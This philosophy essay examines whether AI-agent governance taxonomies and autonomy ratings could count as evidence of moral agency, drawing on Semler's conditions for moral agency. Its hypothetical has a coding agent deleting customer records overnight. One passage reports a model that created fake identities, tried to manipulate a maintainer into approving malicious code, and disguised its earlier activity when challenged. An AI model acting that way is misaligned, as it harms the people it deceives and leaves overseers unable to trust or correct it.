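# Governance taxonomies of agentic AI as evidence for moral agency

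## Moral agency and the vocabulary of agency

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as running code or sending messages to reach a goal. Since 2023, researchers have developed governance taxonomies that grade these systems on features such as autonomy and the range of tasks they can handle, so that developers and regulators can match oversight to risk. Philosophers have an older use of the word "agent", and they call an agent a moral agent if it can act on moral reasons, so that moral requirements apply to what it does. Readers can easily infer that a system is a moral agent from its high score on a governance taxonomy, without noticing that the meaning of "agent" has changed.

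Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, rates its autonomy at L1 to L4. At L1 the user directs everything, and at L5, the highest level, the user only watches. Claude Code reaches the high end of its range when the user switches on auto-approve, which lets it carry out many steps without asking permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience use it in over 40%.

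Suppose a programmer leaves Claude Code running overnight in that mode, and by morning it has deleted a customer's records. A colleague looks up the rating and concludes that because the system is highly autonomous and acted on its own, it is a moral agent and did something wrong.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains in a footnote that "autonomy" means automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. The researchers care about autonomy levels because of safety. The Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents at frontier levels of autonomy and finds published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. But the footnote doesn't settle whether the ratings are evidence of moral agency. A doctor who takes someone's blood pressure for an insurance form may still discover a heart condition, and ratings collected for safety research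 may likewise turn out to be evidence of moral agency. To see whether they are, we need to know what such evidence would have to show.

### Kinds of agency

Agency in general is the capacity to act, as a lion does when it stalks a gazelle, rather than merely to cause things, as a hurricane does when it flattens a house. Writers differ on what else agency requires. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known AI textbook starts from the idea that an agent is just something that acts, and some philosophers count bacteria as agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, state that their account of AI agency does not require humanlike mental states. A robot, for example, can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile with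 several dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons, so a system can have a high degree of agency in one respect and hardly any in another.

Moral agency takes more than this. Nobody thinks the lion has broken a moral rule when it kills the gazelle, because it has no notion of moral rules. A shopkeeper who refunds an overcharge because keeping the money would be dishonest is acting on a moral reason.

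Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. A person can do something wrong without being morally responsible for it. Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), describes a man who is coerced into stealing his coworker's dog. The theft is still wrong, but it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible for it.

A moral patient is a being to whom others owe moral concern for its own sake. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Semler leaves open whether this is true, because assuming it would rule out in advance that a machine without feelings could be a moral agent.

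Legal agency is a relationship, while the other notions concern what a being can do or what others owe it. An attorney, for example, acts for a client, the principal, within the authority the client has given. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think agency law is useful for governing AI agents because it already has rules about loyalty, disclosure and delegation. A legislature could give software the authority to sign contracts for its owner without deciding whether the software knows right from wrong.

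The colleague's argument starts with agency in a very minimal sense and concludes that the software has moral agency. He may also want to conclude that it is responsible, if he plans to blame it for the missing records.

### Four capacities

Philosophers disagree about what moral agency is and what it requires. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, finds eight meanings that writers have given the term, from having moral obligations to being answerable to others. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible. She then identifies four capacities that this seems to require.

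One is intentional action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A patch of ice can injure a pedestrian without acting, because it has no mental states.

Another condition for moral agency is the possession of moral concepts. A toddler who shares his toys only because sharing gets him playmates is following a moral norm, but he would stop as soon as refusing benefited him more, and whether refusing is wrong plays no part in his decision. Using moral words correctly is not enough to show possession either. Semler suggests that a being with concepts should be able to recombine them freely (if it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it can also think that cats are cute), and that one with moral concepts should at least be able to tell moral norms from mere conventions. She grants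 that some AI systems already use moral concepts accurately, but declines to infer that they possess them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as people, similarly cautions that people's high ratings of a model's moral answers are judgments of its outputs and do not establish that the model has moral understanding.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts in Semler's account. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. To be responsive to moral reasons, he has to notice that the possible injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. The third part also means that he would choose differently if the moral facts were different.

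Moral understanding is a grasp of why things are right or wrong. Someone could follow moral rules perfectly, and even weigh them against each other, without knowing why the rules are there. Semler draws on the philosopher Alison Hills to describe understanding as a set of abilities, such as following another person's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

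These four conditions are necessary, but Semler says explicitly in the thesis that she does not take them to be jointly sufficient, so a machine that meets all four might still not be a moral agent.

### The dispute over consciousness

Much of the philosophical case against machine moral agents has relied on the claim that moral agency requires consciousness. Carissa Véliz describes algorithms as moral zombies, which lack autonomy and responsiveness to reasons because they lack sentience. Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Raffaele Rodogno holds that understanding moral wrongness requires moral emotions. Semler argues against all three. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience such as pain. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which only means that the contents of its mental states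 are available to systems like memory and reasoning.

She checks whether any of the four capacities requires feeling, and finds that action does not. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet the belief still leads a traveller to pack a passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.

Moral concepts look harder to possess, because a moral agent needs a concept of pain. Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person who sorts objects by colour using a device that identifies light frequencies. Just as the blind person would miss part of what "red" means, the person without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that this demands too much, since nobody possesses any concept completely. People apply the concept of pain to others without feeling that pain themselves. A being would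 know enough to have obligations if it knew that creatures in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.

Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons to be responsive to them. But people often decide what to do by reasoning, when their feelings are absent or favor the wrong choice. Semler thinks that if we found out someone had made a long run of sensible moral decisions without any feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This seems right to the extent that responsiveness is a matter of how decisions vary with reasons.

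Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. Véliz claims only that one must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are to understand why hurting others is wrong, not that one must have felt every kind of pain. Semler's counterexamples are people who understand something they haven't lived through, such as a man who grasps the moral significance of what women go through at work, or anyone who sees that harming an octopus is wrong without knowing what it is like to be one. Because all of these people are conscious, the examples show that no particular experience is necessary, but they don't refute Véliz's claim. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, that her claim is to that extent speculative, and that she may only have shifted the burden of proof.

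She also appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain why that was wrong and offer compensation, and she suggests we could want nothing more from it. But anyone who thinks understanding requires feeling will say that the zombie doesn't understand its own explanation, so the example is unlikely to persuade them.

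If Semler is right, we can ask whether a coding agent is a moral agent without first solving the problem of consciousness. Otherwise, the agent must also be conscious. Either way, current systems do not qualify by default. In the thesis, from January 2025, Semler concludes that the language models and reinforcement learning systems of the time lacked mental states, and so did not have the first of the required capacities. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible, because responsibility requires commitments the speaker owns, whereas a model's outputs come from a learned probabilistic mapping and have only derived meaning. Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that even if a machine did qualify, its lack of feelings and different moral status would give us grounds for reserving certain decisions for humans.

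### Acting wrongly and being to blame

An agent can have some of the four capacities without the others. Semler's thesis uses them to distinguish two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent ("deontic" means relating to duty and permission) is one whose actions can be morally wrong, and it needs only intentional action and moral concepts. A responsible moral agent, which can deserve blame, also needs responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

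Semler's best example is Lennie in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to. Lennie knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. It seems correct that he has, and that he is not responsible for it. Children old enough to have moral concepts are also examples, and perhaps psychopaths, if they know which acts are wrong but don't see that as a reason to hold back (the evidence is mixed). The coerced dog thief is a weaker example because he is an ordinary adult whom we would normally hold responsible for what he does. His case separates wrongness from responsibility for only one act, and Semler needs an agent for whom they are always separate.

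Semler rejects the view that children are just slightly responsible and need no separate category. She argues that responsibility comes in degrees, and an act can be partly wrong, but a being either can act wrongly or can't. That is not obviously true of a child whose moral concepts are still forming, and she allows for vague boundaries. She responds better to the suggestion that we call a child's punch "wrong" only to teach the child, pointing out that we also say it when the child is out of earshot, and that we say it of what psychopaths do, though the lesson won't help them.

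Semler calls deontic agency the most minimal sense of moral agency that keeps the key features of the concept. A minimal moral agent, in this sense, is a system that acts intentionally and has moral concepts, so its actions can be wrong even if nobody could fairly blame it as they would an adult human. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose less demanding criteria that do not require mental states.

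There is also some reason to set the bar higher. If moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons, then someone who can label an act wrong but never treats that as a reason seems to lack it, yet Semler counts the psychopath as a moral agent. One could add the requirement that a system's moral concepts at least sometimes affect what it does. The test without this requirement is more generous for the colleague, since any system that fails it also fails the stricter version.

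Who did wrong in deleting the customer's records, and who can be blamed for it, depends on what kind of agent Claude Code is. If it is not even a minimal moral agent, the deletion was a bad outcome, and any wrongdoing lies with the people around it. Semler compares this to a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security: when the money disappears, the manager has done wrong but the giraffe has not. If Claude Code is only a minimal moral agent, it did wrong, but there may be nobody who is fully to blame for that wrong, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The colleague can blame Claude Code only if it is a responsible agent.

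He has only the rating, L4, which means that the system could take many steps without anyone's approval. Does that rating, or any other score in a governance taxonomy, bear on whether the system acted intentionally, had any concept of wrongdoing, could have stopped for a moral reason, or understood why it should have stopped?

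## How the governance taxonomies define and grade their dimensions

Claude Code's L4 rating covers only autonomy, but most governance taxonomies use several dimensions. Researchers take much of their vocabulary for comparing AI agents from three taxonomies. A large, mostly academic group published one in 2023, OpenAI published another that year, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published the third in 2025, with scales from 0 to 5. Each taxonomy has four dimensions, but the sets differ, and dimensions with the same name can measure different things.

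### Characteristics that increase agency

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics and hold that the more of these a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has. They do not try to say where agency begins.

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers give it, without their also telling it how.
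- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers have designed or trained it to take decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

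Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose what to open, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the review. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would look through the related work by itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT could to some extent in 2022, and the user would not need to say which papers were relevant, or be able to. The example illustrates underspecification and directness of impact better than goal-directedness, since a search engine also acts as if trained to meet an objective, which is to rank the relevant pages first.

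To apply this taxonomy, you take two systems that do the same task and ask which has more of each characteristic. The taxonomy doesn't define levels. It is modeled on principal–agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. In that theory, a principal gives an agent a task that may take a long time, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf without detailed instructions.

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off their list because they think the word conflates several things they want to keep separate. They borrow the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without a human operator, and point out that many factory robots have a lot of it. But they don't think these robots have agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

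I find the conclusion easier to accept than the reason.

The four characteristics that Chan and colleagues list explain the robot's rating better than its staying in one place or having only intended effects, neither of which relates to any of the four. Engineers have typically programmed the robot's movements in advance, so there is almost no underspecification, and the robot does no planning. It scores high mainly on directness of impact, which Chan and colleagues describe as the closest match to autonomy.

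### Agenticness at OpenAI

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines "agenticness" as the extent to which a system can reach complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and needing little direct supervision. It treats each part of that definition as a dimension and gives a pair of systems to compare on each one.

Goal complexity covers how challenging the system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has higher goal complexity than a classifier that only sorts the same questions by subject. The goal can include requirements for speed, reliability or safety.

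Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which a system can succeed. Settings are more complex when they span several domains, involve several parties, stretch over a long time or require outside tools. A system that plays every board game expertly rates higher than one that is expert only at chess.

Adaptability is how well a system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based automated system because they can deal with requests nobody has made before. Independent execution is the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more of it than a traditional car.

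Shavit and colleagues define agenticness partly in terms of generality, although they say the two are conceptually distinct. A system has greater goal complexity if it can pursue a wider range of goals, and greater environmental complexity if it can succeed across more domains. Scoring a system by these definitions may therefore count its breadth twice.

### Scales from 0 to 5

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from seven definitions of an agent in computer science, the earliest from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook and one of the most recent from Shavit and colleagues. They find autonomy, efficacy and some kind of goal-directedness in all seven, and add generality, though they concede that not every definition makes it explicit. This is a generous reading of the older definitions. Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting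 on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

Three of the dimensions have a plain list of levels.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task by itself; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to close relatives |
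| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over at any time | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks independently, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic |
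| 4 | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works in most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | Performs every human cognitive task in all domains |

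The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a human drives entirely to a car that never needs a driver. Some levels mean different things in the two scales. A level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions while a driver stands ready to take over, whereas an A.3 agent does most tasks alone and consults its principal on the critical ones. The top level differs more, because a passenger can still choose where a level 5 car goes, while nobody controls an A.5 agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider this level of autonomy undesirable unless the system has contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment.

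Driving is also a single activity whose parts engineers can list. The meaning of "most tasks" is much less clear for an agent that writes code, books flights and answers letters. Two people could reasonably give the same agent different grades, A.2 if they consider everything its users ask of it and A.4 if they consider only the jobs it does well.

### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. The score combines judgments of the agent's impact and of the environment where it has that impact.

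An agent that can only observe has no impact. An agent with minor impact makes changes that are typically local and temporary, while one with intermediate impact makes substantial and lasting changes. An agent with comprehensive impact comes close to full control of its surroundings.

The environment may be simulated, like a computer game, in which case someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its outputs and act on them. In a physical environment it handles tangible objects itself, and nobody can simply reset the results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two judgments like this:

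| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The paper doesn't give a formula, but every score above E.0 equals the sum of an impact value (1 for minor, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and an environment value (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical).

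The same medical software may receive different efficacy grades in different environments. If a system with intermediate impact suggests diagnoses to a physician, who decides what to do, its environment is mediated and its efficacy is 2 + 1, or E.3. If the hospital connects it to devices so that it can treat patients directly, its environment is physical and its efficacy is 2 + 2, or E.4.

Claude Code is harder to place. When it deleted the customer's records overnight, the effect was substantial and lasting, so its impact was at least intermediate. But the matrix has no row for digital actions that take effect directly, which is a serious gap because most of a coding agent's actions are of this kind. The environment was not simulated, because the records were real. It was not mediated as defined above, because no human stood between the command and the deletion, and it was not physical,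 because records on a server are not tangible objects. Scoring it as "mediated" gives E.3, and scoring it as "physical" gives E.4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a measure called empowerment could make judgments of impact more precise. Empowerment is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. They put it on a scale from 0 to 1, with intermediate impact starting at 0.33 and comprehensive impact at 0.67. This measure would leave out any harm the agent never observes. For example, a customer's distress at losing her records would not count unless it came back to the agent as an input.

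### Grading goals and breadth

To explain goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more paths to follow in parallel. Goals range in difficulty from switching off a light to choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. They list several possible measures of complexity, including the number of steps in the plan, the number of objectives the agent has to trade off (a search drone has to cover ground, save energy and avoid hazards), and the length of the shortest description of the goal. These measures would often rank goals differently, since a goal with a short description, such as "make money", can take years of planning.

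GC.5 also adds a different kind of ability, because the agent must generate its own goals. The levels from GC.1 to GC.4 require it to handle goals with more and more parts, regardless of who chose them. An agent at GC.5 must also have all the abilities of the lower levels, so a simple robot that kept setting itself trivial targets would not get a higher grade for choosing them.

The generality scale mixes breadth with skill. An agent at G.1 or G.2 has mastered its tasks, while one at G.3 or G.4 only has to operate successfully. This makes it hard to grade an agent that attempts everything but does most of it badly. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite, grades breadth and performance separately and compares performance with that of skilled adults.

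Goal complexity and generality often rise together, but they don't have to. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the framework, contrasts a system that manages the world's air traffic, which has extremely complex goals in one domain, with a household assistant that does simple jobs in many domains.

### Which dimensions correspond

The table matches the dimensions by what they measure. "In part" means that a dimension covers only some of the feature, or covers the feature along with something else.

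| Feature | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working without a human supervisor | Directness of impact (in part) | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world without a human go-between | Directness of impact | None | Efficacy (in part) |
| Size of the effects | None | None | Efficacy |
| Difficulty or structure of goals | Long-term planning (in part) | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
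| Acting as if towards an objective | Goal-directedness | None; the definition presupposes goals | None; GC.0 marks its absence |
| Reaching a goal without instructions on how | Underspecification | Adaptability (in part) | Autonomy and GC.5 (in part) |
| Coping with the unexpected | None | Adaptability | None |
| Complexity of the surroundings | None | Environmental complexity | Generality (in part) |
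| Range of tasks | None | Goal and environmental complexity (in part) | Generality |

Directness of impact has two parts because a system can run without human supervision and still depend on people to act on its output. For example, a chatbot may answer thousands of people with nobody watching, but it changes the world only through what those people do next.

OpenAI and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the name "goal complexity" for different things. Beating a chess grandmaster is complex by OpenAI's definition because it is extremely challenging for a human. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it is only GC.2, a single goal that takes a complex sequence of actions.

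The three taxonomies each grade the factory robot differently. According to Chan and colleagues, it has no agency. By OpenAI's definitions, it is strong on independent execution and weak on everything else, and Shavit and colleagues say that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. But on the efficacy matrix, even minor impact in a physical environment rates E.3, the same as a medical system whose suggestions change how doctors treat their patients.

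*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of testing agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means consistency in memory, context and intent. None of the three older taxonomies has a separate scale for learning, even though 13 of the 21 papers reviewed in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) list it as a feature of agentic AI.

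### Use by researchers and governments

*The AI Agent Index* has used these taxonomies to decide which systems to include. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) adopted the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and listed 67 systems. It excluded, among others, systems with no meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, so a comparison with one familiar product was enough to rule a system out.

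Staufer and colleagues set thresholds for the second edition, drawing on Chan and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, among others. An agent had to reach at least A.3 on autonomy. For goal complexity, it had to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, given a high-level task and no step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools, and it had to handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks. Three tool calls is a low threshold for a criterion that gives "make money" as an example of a high-level objective, but two people applying it will usually agree.

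*Nature* published the framework as a perspective article in August 2026. According to 凤凰网, this version has the same four dimensions, levels from 0 to 5 and four example systems as the 2025 version, and still has no operational measures.

Governments have not adopted the scales in the same way. Raji and Bashir found only one formal governance framework specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. It also has four "dimensions", but these are duties for people and organisations, such as limiting risks in advance and making humans meaningfully accountable, not scales for scoring agents. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) identifies the features that existing definitions cite most often and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system.

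Raji and Bashir's review also conflates two meanings of "agency", since under the heading "moral agency" it mostly discusses the law of principals and agents.

### Ability and permission

Some of these dimensions describe what people let a system do. Others, including goal complexity, generality, adaptability and environmental complexity, describe what it can do. Underspecification also describes ability, since it concerns whether the system can work out for itself how to reach a goal. Goal-directedness describes how the system behaves, and long-term planning describes what its makers designed or trained it for.

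Directness of impact depends heavily on what the agent is permitted to do. A company can raise it quickly by letting an agent send emails without an employee checking them first. Efficacy depends on both the agent's skill and the environment and tools chosen by the people who deploy it.

Autonomy is the most confusing dimension, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control but describe its levels largely by what the principal does. An agent might therefore get A.3 either because it can't make critical decisions well or because its owner doesn't allow it to make them.

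OpenAI's "independent execution" dimension avoids some of this trouble because it requires the system to achieve its goals reliably. If the owner of an unreliable agent stops supervising it, the agent's directness of impact goes up, but its independent execution does not.

The ratings in the AI Agent Index use a scale that is explicitly about permission. It comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. The user is a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3 and an approver at L4. The paper illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and varies only how much the user takes part.

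Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together. The match is rough, since an A.3 agent does most tasks alone. There are also two levels above A.3 but three above L2, so Claude Code's L4 does not correspond neatly to A.4.

Autonomy in this sense is a property of the deployment, so it changes with permissions, tools or supervision even when the model stays the same. When the programmer switched on auto-approve and went to bed, Claude Code became more autonomous but no better at planning or writing code. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people judge AI's causal role in an outcome, relies on the same separation, varying autonomy across its scenarios while keeping efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant.

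*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and finds that their definitions consistently fail to distinguish a model's capabilities from the architecture that turns it into an agent.

### Ranks without distances

The levels from 0 to 5 are ordinal, so they rank systems without specifying how far apart they are. A system at A.4 has more autonomy than one at A.2, but the scale doesn't imply that it has twice as much. There is also no reason to think the step from A.1 to A.2 is as large as the step from A.4 to A.5, where the principal loses all control.

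Adding or averaging the levels therefore has no clear meaning. The efficacy matrix does something close to this, since its cells match a sum of two ranks. That sum treats a move from minor to intermediate impact as equal to a move from a simulated to a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a heuristic and accept that its weightings may need adjustment.

They call a system's four scores its agentic profile and draw it as a four-sided shape with one corner for each dimension. The shape's area depends on the order of the dimensions around the chart, so a bigger shape doesn't necessarily mean a more agentic system. If the axes cross at right angles, the area is half the product of the two diagonals. The shape for a hypothetical system with two scores of 5 and two of 1 has an area of ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 when the 5s are opposite each other, and ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 when they are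 side by side.

Ordinal scores support thresholds like the ones in the AI Agent Index and some comparisons between agents. If one agent scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it has the higher profile. If each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, as with the air traffic system and the household assistant, the scores alone don't determine which is more agentic.

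## The argument from high scores to moral agency

The colleague who blames Claude Code for the deleted records needs an argument that gets from its scores to moral agency. His best one goes like this:

1. Agency comes in degrees.
2. The dimensions of the governance taxonomies track agency, so a system with higher scores has more of it.
3. A moral agent is an agent with enough agency, or with a kind of agency that comes with having enough.
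4. Some current AI agents score high enough.
5. So some current AI agents are at least minimal moral agents.

The phrase about kinds matters because a lion has plenty of agency but is not a moral agent. The colleague can say that an agent gains whatever the lion lacks, such as the ability to weigh many goals against each other, once it scores high enough for goal complexity and generality.

He can defend the words "high enough" by pointing to children. A seven-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong is plausibly a minimal moral agent. But she couldn't plan and carry out a night of programming, and her parents supervise her more closely than the programmer supervised Claude Code. If moral agency depends on how much agency something has, and the child has enough, it seems arbitrary to say that the software has too little.

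Some of what these systems do also looks like wrongdoing, because it would be wrong if a person did it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that AI systems pursue goals nobody explicitly programmed.

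The full argument is a reconstruction, since no author appears to have explicitly used a governance taxonomy as a scale of moral agency, though a few come near it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) grades AI systems on seven dimensions, one of which covers whether a system "has an active inner life or only computes when invoked", but its subject is self-directed behaviour in general. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) draws moral conclusions from a 1-to-5 autonomy scale, but they are about how much protection and respect people owe the system, so they concern moral patients rather than moral agents. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes criteria for "artificial moral agents" built on language models, but explicitly sets aside whether such systems really are moral agents.

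### Constitution, measurement and correlation

How good the argument is depends on what the scores are supposed to have to do with moral agency.

High scores might constitute moral agency rather than merely indicate it, just as having three straight sides is what makes a figure a triangle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their four dimensions "core constitutive properties of AI agency", but that claim is about AI agency, not moral agency. One clear counterexample would refute the constitutive reading. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. They have almost no efficacy as he defines it, yet they can make a promise or tell a lie, so they are moral agents with a very low score on one dimension. A defender of the argument could instead claim that high scores are sufficient for moral agency but not necessary. A counterexample would then have to be a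 system that scores high but has no notion of right and wrong.

Alternatively, the scores might measure moral agency as a thermometer measures temperature. A thermometer is sometimes wrong, but its reading normally rises because the temperature has risen. If the scores work this way, becoming a moral agent should tend to raise a system's score. Claude Code's autonomy rating seems unlikely to work this way, since it reached L4 because someone switched on auto-approve. Psychologists who design tests treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports how people interpret and use it.

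The most modest possibility is that the scores are only correlated with moral agency. Children with bigger feet read better on average because they tend to be older. High scores and moral agency might likewise go together because both depend on something else, such as general intelligence. A high score would then be some evidence of moral agency, but weaker evidence the more often systems that are not moral agents also score high.

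This is the most plausible reading, but it requires high scores to correlate with moral agency among machines, and the only moral agents we can be sure of are human. In people, planning, independence and moral understanding develop together during childhood. Engineers can build a system that plans without taking it through a similar development, so the human pattern may not hold for machines.

Testing for a correlation would also require a measure of moral agency that is separate from the scores. Psychologists have a measure of perceived moral agency. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people see different AI systems, asked participants to rate an entity's ability to make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control. It separately asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible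 for a bad outcome. If the two sets of answers were correlated, we would learn something about how people think of AI, but not whether they are right.

### Agency in degrees

The premise that agency comes in degrees is the easiest to defend, though *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) distinguishes kinds of agency as well as levels. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) argues for a graded scale because Longin thinks the usual theories fail to tell AI systems apart. In his view, the standard theory of intentional action excludes all of them because they lack the mental states it requires. A broader theory, from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires only that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings and actively regulate its interactions with them according to its own norms or goals. Even a living cell meets these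 conditions, and Longin thinks every AI system does too.

He therefore puts the broad theory at the bottom of a scale and the standard theory at the top. Between them he proposes a "minimal theory of mind", which includes keeping track of where someone last came across an object. A child who can do this doesn't need a full understanding of beliefs to predict that her brother will look for his ball where he left it, even though she has seen it moved.

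Longin says that if an artificial system counted as an agent, it could be a moral agent and bear responsibility for its actions. This is the colleague's step from agency to moral agency, but Longin doesn't argue for it, and he says only that such a system could be a moral agent, not that it would be one. His scale also gives the step little support, because a system reaches the top by having mental states that cause its behaviour in the right way. A system might plan further ahead, work in more domains and lose all its supervisors without acquiring such states.

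Whether AI systems reach even the bottom of the scale is disputed. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same three conditions to large language models and conclude that these models are not agents. Longin argues that an AI system distinguishes itself from its environment because engineers program it to interact with that environment, but this is equally true of a thermostat.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a spectrum that covers both artificial and biological systems, and argues that systems capable of self-referential reasoning can have degrees of free will and moral reasoning. These capacities are much closer to moral agency than what the three governance taxonomies grade, and none of the taxonomies has a dimension for self-referential reasoning.

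Formosa and colleagues take the opposite view in *AI and the Relationship Between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2026), arguing that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy. Their view is compatible with the systems scoring high, because an agent that works without supervision gets a high autonomy score whether or not its autonomy is genuine in the philosophers' sense. It challenges the premise that the scores track agency.

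### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offer a route to moral agency that avoids the mind altogether. They give three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity means that the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

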